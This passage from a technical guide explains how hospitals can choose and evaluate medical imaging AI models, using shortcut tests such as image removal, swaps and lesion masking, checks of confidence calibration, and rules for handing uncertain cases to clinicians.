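| Second hospital, zero-shot | 72.0% | 8 of 47 |
| Second hospital, same type of probe, no local training | 65.9% | 0 of 47 |
| Second hospital, probe recalibrated on local cases | 76.8% | 6 of 47 |

The first hospital's results support using the probe. The probe used scans from four contrast phases and the zero-shot test used only one, but a probe limited to that same phase still reached about 76%. RADAR's features therefore contained much of the information needed to tell the tumours apart, even though its ready-made scores did not reflect it well. The probe may also have relied on clues outside the tumour, since 66% of the patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common primary liver cancer, had cirrhosis.

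At the second hospital, the ranking depends on which error matters more. The transferred probe got five fewer scans right than zero-shot use, a difference that could easily be chance with 82 scans. It called 14 of 35 haemangiomas malignant but missed no cancers. Patients whose haemangioma was called malignant would have had unnecessary tests, whereas a patient whose cancer was called a haemangioma might have had no further investigation.

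Recalibration raised accuracy but also introduced six of those dangerous errors. The probe's AUROC for separating cancer from haemangioma stayed at 0.96, so recalibration mainly shifted the decision threshold. Recalibration treated all errors as equally serious, whereas a clinician would consider some worse than others.

Zero-shot results also varied between hospitals. On arterial-phase scans, RADAR misclassified 55% of cancers as haemangioma at the first hospital and 17% at the second.

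The choice of base model mattered at least as much as the mode. Yamagishi and colleagues also tested Merlin, a 3D model trained on 15,331 abdominal CT scans with reports and diagnosis codes (*Merlin*, 2024). With a linear probe, Merlin reached only 60.9% at the first hospital, and 32.9% at the second without recalibration.

### Combining broad and specialist models

SmartX Lab's *Towards generalizable AI in medicine via Generalist–Specialist Collaboration* describes GSCo, a method that combines a general medical chat model, MedDr, with ten small networks fine-tuned for each dataset. The small networks predict a diagnosis and retrieve similar labelled cases, and MedDr uses both to give the final answer. A hospital can train the small networks on its own patients' data without retraining MedDr or sharing images.

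In one test, the specialist models were trained on one collection of skin images, and all the models were tested on another. MedDr alone had an F1 of 0.755, the best specialist had 0.829, and the combination had 0.842. One specialist could therefore provide most of the improvement over MedDr alone, and a simple vote among the ten specialists might have provided the rest. The combination had a larger advantage on chest X-ray reports, where its F1 for clinical findings was 36.4%, compared with 33.0% for the best specialist.

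Wrong advice from the specialists can still lead MedDr to miss tumours. In the preprint *GSCo* (2024), the researchers made every specialist answer "normal" on a set of pathology images, and MedDr correctly identified 67.6% of the tumours and missed the rest. The preprint also says that the method needs further study in clinical practice.

Developers can instead combine the two approaches during training by using outlines from specialist segmentation models to direct a vision-language model's attention to organs and lesions. The hospital then needs to run only one model, but it can't add its own specialist model without retraining the combined model.

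### A decision procedure

A team can choose a mode in five steps:

1. Set aside the test cases, then count the remaining patients with the rarest finding that matters. The total number of images is a poor guide, as IU-Xray's 20 pneumothoraces show.
2. Check whether the model's weights are available.
3. Use the table below to choose which modes to try. If a specialist tool for the finding already exists, run it on the same cases.
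4. Set each candidate's threshold according to the cost of errors, and compare the candidates' expected costs on the validation cases.
5. Choose the simplest candidate unless a more complicated one is clearly better. Freeze it and run the test once.

No study has established exact cut-offs for the number of labels, so the ones here are rough judgements from the evidence.

| Patients with the finding, excluding the test set | With open weights | With a hosted chat model |
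|---|---|---|
| None | Zero-shot, only to order the reading list | Zero-shot, only for drafts that a radiologist checks against the images |
| 1 to 20 | A probe kept close to the text prompts | In-context examples |
| 20 to 100 | A regularised linear probe | In-context examples chosen by similarity |
| More than 100 | A linear probe and fine-tuning | In-context examples, and fine-tuning if the vendor offers it |

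With fewer than about 50 positive test cases, the team can't measure sensitivity well in any mode, so nobody should take a negative result as reassurance.

In the earlier example of flagging pneumothorax on emergency chest radiographs, a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose 2% of patients have the condition, and the hospital has an open-weight matching model and 220 patients with a confirmed pneumothorax. The team reserves 5,000 consecutive cases for the test, including 100 of these patients. It uses another 80 for training and the remaining 40 for validation, along with patients without pneumothorax from the same scanners.

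With more than 100 positive patients left for development, the team tries a linear probe and fine-tuning, and keeps zero-shot use as a baseline. The validation results in this invented example are:

| Mode | Pneumothoraces found | Specificity | Missed per 1,000 patients | False alarms per 1,000 | Cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 28 of 40 | 97% | 6 | 29 | 143 |
| Linear probe | 36 of 40 | 95% | 2 | 49 | 87 |
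| Fine-tuning | 34 of 40 | 97% | 3 | 29 | 86 |

The weighted error count is 19 times the number of misses plus the number of false alarms. At 2% prevalence, fine-tuning has the highest accuracy (96.8%), followed by zero-shot use (96.5%) and the probe (94.9%). But by weighted error count, the probe and the fine-tuned model are practically equal, and both are much better than zero-shot use. The team chooses the probe because it is simpler to retrain.

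On the test set, the frozen probe detects 88 of the 100 pneumothoraces, with a 95% interval from 80% to 93%. If the team had decided beforehand that the lower end must be at least 80%, and the specificity is also acceptable, the probe is good enough to set the order of the reading list. Its 12 misses would rule it out for sending patients home without a radiologist's reading.

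## Testing whether the model reads the image or relies on shortcuts

The pneumothorax probe in the last example found 88 of 100 cases, but we can't tell from that figure whether it responded to air around the lung or to something that often accompanies it, such as the look of X-rays taken with the portable machine used for the sickest patients. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label without being a sign of the disease. Chat models can also take a shortcut by guessing from the question and the answer options.

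A hospital can test for both by changing one thing at a time and counting how many answers change. Most of these tests reuse the labelled development cases. Chat models can give different answers for the same image on different runs, so the team should first run the unchanged cases twice and use the share of answers that change as a baseline.

### Removing the image

If a model does nearly as well without the image, it is getting the answers from the text. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six chat models this way on published case quizzes. *Nature Medicine* published the study in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*. In the preprint, removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 80.9% to 67.6% on quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on those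 from *JAMA*.

A small drop in accuracy when the image is removed does not always indicate a flaw in the model, since a detailed case history may be enough for the diagnosis. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Guessing among the five options would score 20%. The researchers also shuffled the order of the options.

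| Model | With image | With image, options shuffled | No image | No image, options shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 70.9% | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 70.3% | 37.1% | 33.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 61.7% | 64.0% | 37.7% | 31.4% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 58.9% | 55.4% | 33.7% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 46.9% | 3.4% | 0.6% |

GPT-4o scored worst without the image because it usually declined to answer. A clinician would want it to decline in that situation, so the team should count refusals separately here too.

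The other models relied partly on the answer options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20.0%. With the image it rose to 90.9%, because the wrong options were now easy to rule out. The models may also have memorised some of the questions, which are public.

The result of the removal test depends on how the prompt is worded. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, left out the images without telling the models, and four chat models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. GPT-5.1 did markedly worse when they told it that there was no image and that it should guess. A team that uses the second wording will underestimate how well models can answer its questions without the images.

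Leaving the image out without telling the model also simulates a failed upload. In a separate test, models described details of missing images more than 60% of the time. The diagnoses Gemini 3 Pro invented were biased towards serious disease, including melanoma and heart attack. The hospital's software should therefore confirm that an image has arrived before it shows any answer.

The models in the preprint were already out of date when the journal published the study, so its scores are weak evidence about current products. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, tested nine newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. When a plain grey image replaced each of 183 scans, none of the nine reported the finding, and all responded with a request for a better image. The prompt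 offered that option, which may explain part of the improvement. The same models did much worse when only the lesion was missing.

### Swapping in another patient's image

A swap keeps the question and replaces the image with another patient's. The answer should change if the new patient has the opposite diagnosis and stay the same if the diagnosis is the same. A team needs both swaps, because a model that changes its answers at random would look sensitive to the image if the team tested only opposite diagnoses.

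Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, ran both on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays and counted how many of each model's correct answers changed. For comparison, they used RAD-DINO, the chest X-ray encoder, with a linear probe for each finding and no text input.

| Model | Changed, opposite diagnosis | Changed, same diagnosis | Difference |
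|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO with linear probes | 59.5% | 17.7% | 41.8 points |
| Gemma 4 26B | 53.6% | 22.3% | 30.9 points |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 53.5% | 23.9% | 29.6 points |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 48.4% | 25.7% | 22.7 points |
| Mistral Small 4 | 15.0% | 13.6% | 1.4 points |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Every answer LLaVA-Med gave was yes. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the diagnosis stayed the same as when it reversed, so they did not follow the disease. The top four models clearly used the image, but they kept 40% to 52% of their original answers when those answers had become wrong. Some of this may be due to errors in the labels, which come mostly from reports. Still, two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 of these cases, while the models scored 50% to 73%.

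Accuracy alone would not have shown which models ignored the image. A text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3% on the full question set, higher than Mistral and LLaVA-Med. On a subset in which every patient had the finding, it scored 91.8% by nearly always answering yes. A test set for yes-or-no questions therefore needs patients with and without the finding, and a text-only model is a useful baseline.

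Gu and colleagues tried a harder swap on 40 quiz questions, replacing each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret this as reliance on learned pairings of image and answer, but the evidence is ambiguous. GPT-5 still picked the new correct answer about half the time, which it could hardly have done without using the image. The new images may also have been harder to read, as they acknowledge.

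### Reversing the options and rewording the question

The order of the answer options carries no medical information, so changing it should not affect a model's answers. When the options were shuffled, GPT-5 answered 10 fewer of the 175 quiz questions correctly without the images and 8 more correctly with them. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The order of the answer options had a much larger effect on a smaller medical model. McLaughlin and colleagues asked MedGemma 4B to choose between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" for 100 chest X-rays. It was right on 56 when "pneumonia" came first and on 75 when it came second. The reported F1 scores imply that it found 6 of the 50 pneumonias in the first order and 25 in the second, with no false alarms in either.

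Medical tuning did not remove this weakness. The general Gemma model was right on 56 images in one order and 52 in the other, so the tuned model was less stable than the general one. The order made no difference to LLaVA-Med's score, but only because it gave every image the same answer. A model can pass the order test without using the image, so the team should run the swap test first.

When a team rewords a question, it should count how many answers change, since accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many do. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), rewording changed 37.6% of one model's answers about breast density but raised its accuracy by only 1.3 points, because most changes were from one wrong answer to another. On questions about BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, rewording changed 5% to 22% of answers,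 depending on the model.

A radiologist should check that a reworded question still means the same thing. *PSF-Med* (2026) lists chest X-rays on which MedGemma 4B reversed its answer when the question was reworded. On one, it answered that the lung was not hyperinflated but that the X-ray showed "signs of hyperinflation", which is a contradiction. On another, it answered that there was a pneumothorax but no "collapsed lung". The second pair of questions is a less fair test, because doctors use "collapse" for atelectasis as well as for pneumothorax.

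### Masking the lesion and masking everything else

A swap changes the whole image, so it can't show which part the model used. To find out, the team covers the lesion and checks whether a correct "yes" becomes a "no". It also covers an area of the same size elsewhere, because covering any part of the image may change the answer.

Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out regions that radiologists had marked on 452 chest X-rays. MedGemma 1.5 changed 33.5% of its correct answers when the mask covered the finding, and 15.3% when it covered a comparable area elsewhere, usually the mirror-image position. The figures for Qwen3-VL were 17.5% and 13.5%, which is much weaker evidence that it relied on the marked region.

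RAD-DINO changed only 6.3% of its correct answers when the mask covered the finding, even though it was the most accurate system and followed the diagnosis best in the swap test. It receives no text, so it must have used the image. It may have relied on signs outside the mask, such as a second affected area or fluid elsewhere in the chest, or on a shortcut. A model that keeps its answer after masking therefore needs further investigation, but it doesn't necessarily ignore the disease.

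Black rectangles also don't resemble anything in a real scan. Gurram and colleagues instead used an inpainting program to replace the lesion with plausible tissue, and made a matching edit elsewhere in each image as a control. Their images included chest X-rays, CT, MRI, breast ultrasound and colonoscopy.

| Model | Correct when the lesion was visible | Reported it after erasure | Reported a finding on unedited images without a lesion |
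|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% |

These figures overstate the problem, because the program did not always fully remove the lesion. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who did not know which images were edited, still saw the finding in 16 of the 36 erased images. On the 20 images they judged free of it, the nine models together still reported it 43.3% of the time (95% interval 32% to 56%). The models do fail this test, but a hospital that uses software to erase lesions needs a specialist to check the edited images.

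The opposite test covers everything except the lesion and a margin around it. If the model still answers correctly, the lesion is enough for it to recognise the disease. A failure is harder to interpret, because radiologists also need the surrounding anatomy to read many findings. The team has to cut the same windows from images of healthy patients, or the model could infer the answer from the window's size and position.

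Testers can also use real pairs of images, which need no editing. A hospital can use radiographs of the same patient before and after a pneumothorax resolves, provided that the drain is visible in both or neither. Gurram and colleagues paired 103 colonoscopy frames showing a polyp with frames without one from the same videos. Gemini 4 Argon found 68% of the polyps and did not report a polyp in at least 79% of the other frames.

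Gurram and colleagues also used LoRA to tune a small model, MedScope-4B, on erased and control images like those in their test. The tuned model reported only 9.6% of erased lesions, far fewer than any of the nine commercial models, but it did no better than the untuned model on the real colonoscopy pairs. Training on the kind of edits used in a test can improve the test score without making the model better at reading real scans.

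### Why a heatmap over the lesion is not proof

Many imaging tools colour the parts of a scan that supposedly mattered most to the answer. Some of these heatmaps show attention, the weight a model gives to each image patch when it combines information from all of them. In a simplified model with one attention step, the evidence for "yes" is

evidence = Σ (attention to patch × what the patch contributes towards "yes")

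Suppose a patch with a pneumothorax has an attention weight of 70% and a patch with a chest drain has 30%, but their contributions before weighting are 0.1 and 2.0. After weighting, the pneumothorax adds 0.07 and the drain adds 0.60. The attention heatmap is brightest over the pneumothorax, although the drain supplied about 90% of the evidence.

Other heatmaps show how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. They don't show what would happen if the whole lesion disappeared, because the model might then use another clue. Heatmaps are also coarse. A chest drain often runs through the same area as the air it removes, so one bright patch can cover both.

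Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, point out that such maps measure attribution, not whether the model's behaviour depends on the region. The maps also require access to the model's internals, which hosted chat models rarely provide. A box that a chat model draws around a finding doesn't show that the model relied on that region either, since it could have inferred the finding from the text and then drawn the box where that disease usually occurs.

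A heatmap or box is more useful as a guide to what to test next. The method in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds the image region linked to each phrase of a report, disrupts that region and queries the model again. Similarly, if a suspicious heatmap highlights the letter marking the side of the film, a team can cover the letter and see whether the model's score falls.

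### How shortcuts enter during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning teaches a model to use any feature that predicts the label in the training images. Suppose a hospital collects 100 radiographs with a pneumothorax and 900 without. Of the 100, 80 show a chest drain because the patient had already been treated, and 2 of the 900 show a drain placed for another reason. A model that detects only drains would reach 80% sensitivity and 99.8% specificity on similar images. But it would miss every untreated pneumothorax in the emergency department, where the tool is supposed to find them.

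The letters and labels on a film can be enough to identify the hospital it came from, so a model can also use them as a shortcut when the disease is more common at one site, as in the pooled mammography collections. In 2018, Zech and colleagues found that a pneumonia classifier could exploit such a difference between hospitals.

MedScope-4B, a recent chat model, answered "absent" for all 100 patients with a pneumothorax in one test and all 48 in another. Only 54 of the roughly 7,000 chest X-ray examples in its first training stage asked about pneumothorax, and the correct answer to 80% of those was "absent". The model could have learned a shortcut from these questions, answering "absent" whenever a question contained the word "pneumothorax".

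The training questions may not be the whole explanation. Versions saved after the first and second training stages each found 40% of pneumothoraces on full-resolution films, so the third stage or the low resolution of some test images may have contributed. Gurram and colleagues partly fixed the problem by retraining the model with added films from 150 patients with a pneumothorax and 150 without. The retrained model found 53 of the 100 pneumothoraces and raised five false alarms among 100 patients without one.

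Tuning can also teach a chat model to answer without the image. Zafar and colleagues compared a general model with a version that other developers had tuned on medical images and questions. Across 400 questions, accuracy without images was 34.5% for the general model and 54.8% for the tuned one. With images, accuracy rose only from 56.5% to 58.8%. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On the benchmark's held-out questions, it outscored both the leading chat models and radiologists.

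A team that fine-tunes a chat model can run the same control by tuning a second copy on the same questions with every image left blank. If the copy does nearly as well as the model tuned with images, the questions need rewriting. To test for shortcuts in the images, the team can add patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax, and patients with an untreated pneumothorax. It should then report sensitivity separately for patients with and without a drain.

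### Splitting the results by scanner, site and patient group

Average performance can hide a group of patients for whom the model fails. The team should calculate sensitivity and specificity at its planned operating threshold for each scanner, site, sex, age band and ethnic group. AUROC alone is not enough, because the model may rank patients equally well within every group and still miss more disease in a group whose scores all run slightly lower.

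Computing the AUROC separately for each scanner or site is a good test for shortcuts. If the AUROC is 0.90 overall but only 0.60 within each scanner, the model gets much of its apparent skill from recognising the scanner.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested chest X-ray models, including CheXzero, for diagnostic gaps between demographic groups, using five collections from around the world. The models failed to diagnose disease in marginalised groups more often than board-certified radiologists did, and the gap was wider for Black women. The models' embeddings also contained more information about patients' demographics than radiologists could read from the images. The models could therefore have used demographics as a shortcut, but these findings don't prove that they did, because sicker patients,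 different scanners or less accurate labels in one group could also produce a gap.

Results of the swap and masking tests can also vary between groups. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, Gemma 4 changed 61% of its correct answers after an opposite-diagnosis swap for patients under 50, compared with 48% for those aged 70 or over. It also responded more to masking on films taken from back to front, the standard view for patients who can stand, than on films taken from front to back. Enlarged hearts were more common on the back-to-front films, so the view itself may not be the cause.

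Finding no significant gap between groups is weak evidence of equal performance when one group is small. For example, if the model detects the disease in 18 of the 20 patients who have it in one ethnic group, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in that group runs from 70% to 97%.

### Which tests come first in each mode

| Use | Tests to run first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, matching model | Masking, group splits, rewording | Every patient gets the same sentences, so the ranking depends on the images and any shortcuts in them |
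| Zero-shot, chat model | Image removal, swaps, option order, rewording | The model can answer from the text |
| Few-shot, in-context examples | Removing or swapping only the new image | The model can copy an answer from the examples |
| Few-shot, linear probe | Masking, group splits | The probe receives no text, but it can learn shortcuts from a few training images |
| Fine-tuning | Group splits, masking, real pairs and, for a chat model, a copy tuned on blank images | Tuning can teach shortcuts in both images and text |

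Reversing the options does not change a matching model's scores, because the program scores each sentence separately. Removing the image is equally uninformative for a probe, because the probe would then give every patient the same score.

A chat model that fails the removal or swap test is unfit to read scans, even if it looks accurate, because its answers do not depend enough on the patient's image. If the masking result is poor, a radiologist should first review the cases, since the model may have used a genuine sign outside the mask. If sensitivity is clearly lower for one group, the hospital should not use the tool for that group until it has fixed the cause and tested the new version.

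## When the model's confidence can be believed

A model that responds to the image still makes mistakes on some patients, and a clinician would like its confidence to show which ones. For that, the confidence has to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. It also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and a model can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

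### Calibration and its error measure

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts N answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers n in each bin b:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 60%, of which 55 are right:

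ECE = (100/200) × |0.70 − 0.90| + (100/200) × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.125

The confidence here is always too high, by an average of 12.5 percentage points. The ECE alone would not show the direction of the error, because it is calculated from the absolute size of each gap.

A low ECE does not make the confidence useful. The model in the example was right on 125 of 200 questions, so if it gave every answer a confidence of 62.5%, its ECE would be 0, but the confidence would not help separate right answers from wrong ones. In a screening programme with 2% prevalence, a model that called every patient healthy with 98% confidence would also have an ECE of 0. A team should calculate the ECE for positive calls separately and report the AUROC of the confidence, which here means the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the 200-answer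 example, this is only 0.58.

Small test sets make calibration look worse than it is. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 90% confidence, the measured gap between its confidence and its accuracy will average about 7 percentage points by chance alone. With 100 answers, it will average about 2.4 points.

### Where the confidence comes from

| Mode | Source of the confidence | Main weakness |
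|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, matching model | Scaled similarities between the image and each sentence | The scale comes from pretraining on a different task |
| Chat model, with or without examples | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | Different wordings of one answer share the probability |
| Chat model, with or without examples | A number the model states | The number is generated text |
| Chat model, with or without examples | Agreement across repeated runs | A repeated error looks certain |
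| Linear probe or fine-tuned classifier | The classifier's output | The output reflects the mix of cases in training |

Token probabilities work best when the answer is a single word such as "yes". If a chat model gives "small effusion" a probability of 40% and "a little pleural fluid" 35%, neither number is its confidence that fluid is present. Measuring how often repeated runs agree avoids this problem if the program first groups answers with the same meaning. This method takes at least ten runs per question, according to *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026). It fails at a temperature of 0, where every run should give the same answer.

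Asking the model to state its confidence takes less computation and works with any hosted chat model. But Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Confidence*, point out that a statement like "90% confident" is also generated text, and depends on the wording of the prompt, the output format and the rewards used in training. They trained small classifiers on the internal states of two frozen chat models, one of them MedGemma 1.5, to predict whether each answer was right. These predictions separated right answers from wrong ones better than the stated confidence did. The method needs open weights and a set of questions with known answers.

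Xie and colleagues also extended the image-swap test to confidence. They replaced each image with a real one that had a different correct answer, kept the cases where the model went from right to wrong, and counted how often its confidence fell. A result of 50% means the model's confidence does not respond to the evidence in the image. A hospital that already runs the swap test can do the same by recording the model's confidence before and after each swap.

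A probe trained on only a few images can become overconfident. Once it separates those images perfectly, larger weights still lower its training loss. Without regularisation, training therefore pushes its scores towards 0% and 100%, regardless of the real uncertainty.

### Zero-shot and prompt-tuned matching models

In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) measured calibration in 1,638 runs on retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. They tested eight matching models zero-shot and after prompt tuning with 16 labelled images per class. They then tuned each model on one collection and tested it on others.

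Prompt tuning lowered BiomedCLIP's average expected calibration error (ECE) across two chest X-ray collections from 20.1 to 7.8 percentage points. The table compares the three conditions on the same test collections. Its retinal figures are averages over three collections, and its chest X-ray figures come from one.

| Model and images | Zero-shot | Tuned on the same collection | Tuned on another collection |
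|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, retina | 4% right, ECE 27.5 | 72% right, ECE 4.2 | 33% right, ECE 33.7 |
| BiomedCLIP, retina | 61% right, ECE 14.1 | 71% right, ECE 3.5 | 59% right, ECE 15.1 |
| BiomedCLIP, chest X-ray | 84% right, ECE 10.7 | 83% right, ECE 7.0 | 75% right, ECE 9.0 |
| MedCLIP, chest X-ray | 79% right, ECE 28.7 | 79% right, ECE 29.3 | 79% right, ECE 29.0 |

In these tests, prompt tuning mostly made the models' confidence more reliable when the tuning and test images came from the same source, though it can have the opposite effect. The benefit disappeared on retinal images from a different source, where BiomedCLIP's confidence was slightly less reliable than it had been zero-shot and CLIP's was off by a third of the full 0–100% scale.

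MedCLIP's large error has a different cause. The published figures imply that its confidence averaged about 50% on one chest X-ray collection and 33% on the other, as expected when a model can barely separate two or three candidate sentences. It was right on 79% of the first collection, so its confidence was far too low, and it was nearly the same for every patient. Most of the other models were also underconfident, so a clinician who assumes that AI is always overconfident would misread them.

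Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration. Among six prompt-tuning methods on retinal images, one of the most accurate, PromptSRC, was right about 72% of the time but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 11.5 points. Three others with accuracies between 68% and 75% had ECEs below 5 points. In one test of prompt wording, "a photo of a" gave more stable calibration across image collections than any of the phrases that named the eye disease.

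### Chat models at different sizes

Byun and colleagues tested eight open-weight chat models on questions from three public sets of radiology images. They asked each question 20 times and used agreement among the answers as the measure of confidence. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then average confidence.

| Family | 2 billion parameters | 7 or 8 billion | 32 to 38 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
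| Qwen3-VL | 56%, 86% | 61%, 94% | 65%, 95% |
| InternVL3 | 55%, 77% | 62%, 81% | 55%, 77% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | – | 43%, 64% | 47%, 75% |

Every model was overconfident, by 19 to 34 points. Larger models were usually more accurate but also more confident, so their overconfidence did not shrink consistently. The largest Qwen model mostly gave the same answers from run to run, yet it was wrong on about a third of the questions. A clinician who repeats a question to a chat model and gets the same answer therefore learns little about whether that answer is correct.

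The gap was wider for free-text answers than for questions with set options. Prompting the models to reason step by step, or warning them that wrong answers would be penalized, did not reliably help. All eight are general models, so these results do not show how a medically tuned model would behave.

### RadLE 2.0

The first RadLE test asked for one diagnosis and gave models no way to express uncertainty. RadLE 2.0 has 200 cases and lets a model either answer "I don't know" or give a diagnosis with a confidence rating from 0 to 4. The Decoder reported that the lab tested 16 models and a panel of radiologists.

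A high-confidence answer earns full points if it is right and loses the same number if it is wrong. "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum total is 2,000, so full points are 10 per case. The article does not give the points for the middle levels of confidence.

The radiologists scored 988.7. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, about three-quarters of that. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest plain accuracy, close to the radiologists', but it did not have the highest score. An invented example with two models that always answer at full confidence shows how this can happen:

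| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 110 | 90 | 0 | 55% | 200 |
| Model B | 90 | 20 | 90 | 45% | 700 |

Model A makes 20 more correct diagnoses than model B, but also 70 more wrong ones at full confidence. Under this scoring, a confident answer raises the expected score only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. A hospital might require a much higher chance, since a confident wrong diagnosis can do more harm than a right one does good. If each error subtracted 30 points instead of 10, model A would score −1,600 and model B 300.

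Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first on a third measure, which combined the reliability of the answers a model gave, the share of cases it handled alone, and how well it passed uncertain cases to a specialist. The best model therefore depends on whether a hospital wants the most correct diagnoses, the fewest confident errors, or the most useful division of work.

The open-weight models and those trained for medicine did badly, according to The Decoder. They attempted almost every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. This matters to hospitals that prefer such models so that patient data can stay on their own computers. The research team found that several models would have scored much better if they had declined more cases.

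The radiologists themselves scored less than half of the maximum. They may have made many errors or often chosen low confidence or "I don't know", and the total score doesn't show which. The lab plans to keep adding models and has announced a full paper that will analyze the errors. As of early December 2026, neither the paper nor scores for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra appeared to be out.

### Correcting the confidence afterwards

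A team with labelled cases can recalibrate a model, which means learning how its stated confidence relates to its real accuracy and correcting for the difference. Platt scaling does this with two fitted numbers, a and b, where c is the original confidence:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × c + b)))

For the 200 answers in the first example, a = 2.16 and b = −1.09 turn 90% confidence into 70% and 60% into 55%, and would turn 75% into 63%. Temperature scaling is a simpler, related method that fits only one number. In a matching model, it amounts to replacing the scale that multiplies the similarities.

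Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy does not fall as confidence rises. Suppose a model is right on 60 of 100 answers at 70% confidence, 55 of 100 at 80%, and 75 of 100 at 90%. Accuracy drops between the first two groups, so the method pools them and gives both a corrected confidence of 57.5%. The third group gets 75%. Isotonic regression can fit a more irregular relationship between confidence and accuracy than Platt scaling, but with few cases it also fits random variation in the data.

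Byun and colleagues tried both methods on the stated confidence of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Average ECE | Before | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with set options | 0.243 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| Free-text questions | 0.419 | 0.042 | 0.035 |

The best prompt change tested reduced the free-text calibration error only to 0.356. The corrected figures look better than they should. The remaining error was about 0.10 when measured with bins that each held the same number of answers, and the questions used to fit the correction came from the same collections as the test questions.

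Recalibration can make a model's confidence less reliable. Sharifdeen and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised the ECE of prompt-tuned BiomedCLIP on retinal images from 3.9 to 6.6 points. They also ranked seven calibration methods, including no correction, on the original collection and again on images from elsewhere. None of the 30 comparisons showed a significant positive relationship between the two rankings, so the method that works best at one hospital may not work best at another.

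Platt scaling also cannot change which answers receive the highest confidence. On questions with set options, the agreement-based confidence of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.551 both before and after scaling, little better than chance. A clinician could use the scaled confidence to get a fair estimate of how often the model is right overall, but it would be almost no help in identifying which answers are wrong.

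Improving the ranking requires new information. Byun and colleagues asked each question ten times about the original image and ten times about a slightly altered copy, calculated a hallucination score from the differences between the answers, and added it to the Platt formula. The AUROC rose by an average of 5.3 points across their eight models, and by more on free-text questions.

Recalibration needs few labels. Their version, which fits three numbers, gained most of its benefit from 10 to 25 labelled examples and levelled off at 100 to 200. Ordinary Platt scaling fits two. A team also needs separate cases to check the result, and because chance can distort the results in small bins, the check needs at least as many labels as the fitting. If the output is a probability of disease, these cases should match the clinic's real mix of patients, as should the validation set in fine-tuning.

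### Handing uncertain cases to a person

If a wrong answer costs C and a person's reading costs R, the expected cost of accepting the model's answer is (1 − p) × C, where p is the probability that it is right. Accepting it is cheaper when

p > 1 − R / C

If an error is 20 times as bad as having a clinician read the case, the program should abstain whenever its confidence is below 95%. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) attributes the rule of abstaining below a fixed probability to Chow, and warns that a model with uncalibrated confidence is not really following it, however often it abstains. If answers given with 95% confidence are right only 70% of the time, the program will accept many cases on which it should have abstained.

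*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested language models on a Spanish exam for doctors applying to specialist training. On this exam, answering a question raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 25%. Each question has four options, so a model's highest probability is always at least 25%, and a rule based on raw confidence would never leave a blank. The paper instead sorted each model's answers on seven other exams into ten equal groups by confidence, then used the accuracy of the matching group to estimate the chance that a new answer was right. A hospital can build the same kind of lookup table from its past cases.

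Handing cases over reduces errors only to the extent that the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the 200-answer example, passing on the less confident half lowers the error rate among the remaining answers from 37.5% to 30%, so the hospital gives up half of the automation for a small gain. Any reported reduction in errors should therefore be accompanied by the share of cases handed over. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes chest X-ray models that make up to a third fewer errors by abstaining on individual findings. That reduction could be worthwhile if the models abstain on 5% of findings, but too small if they abstain on 50%.

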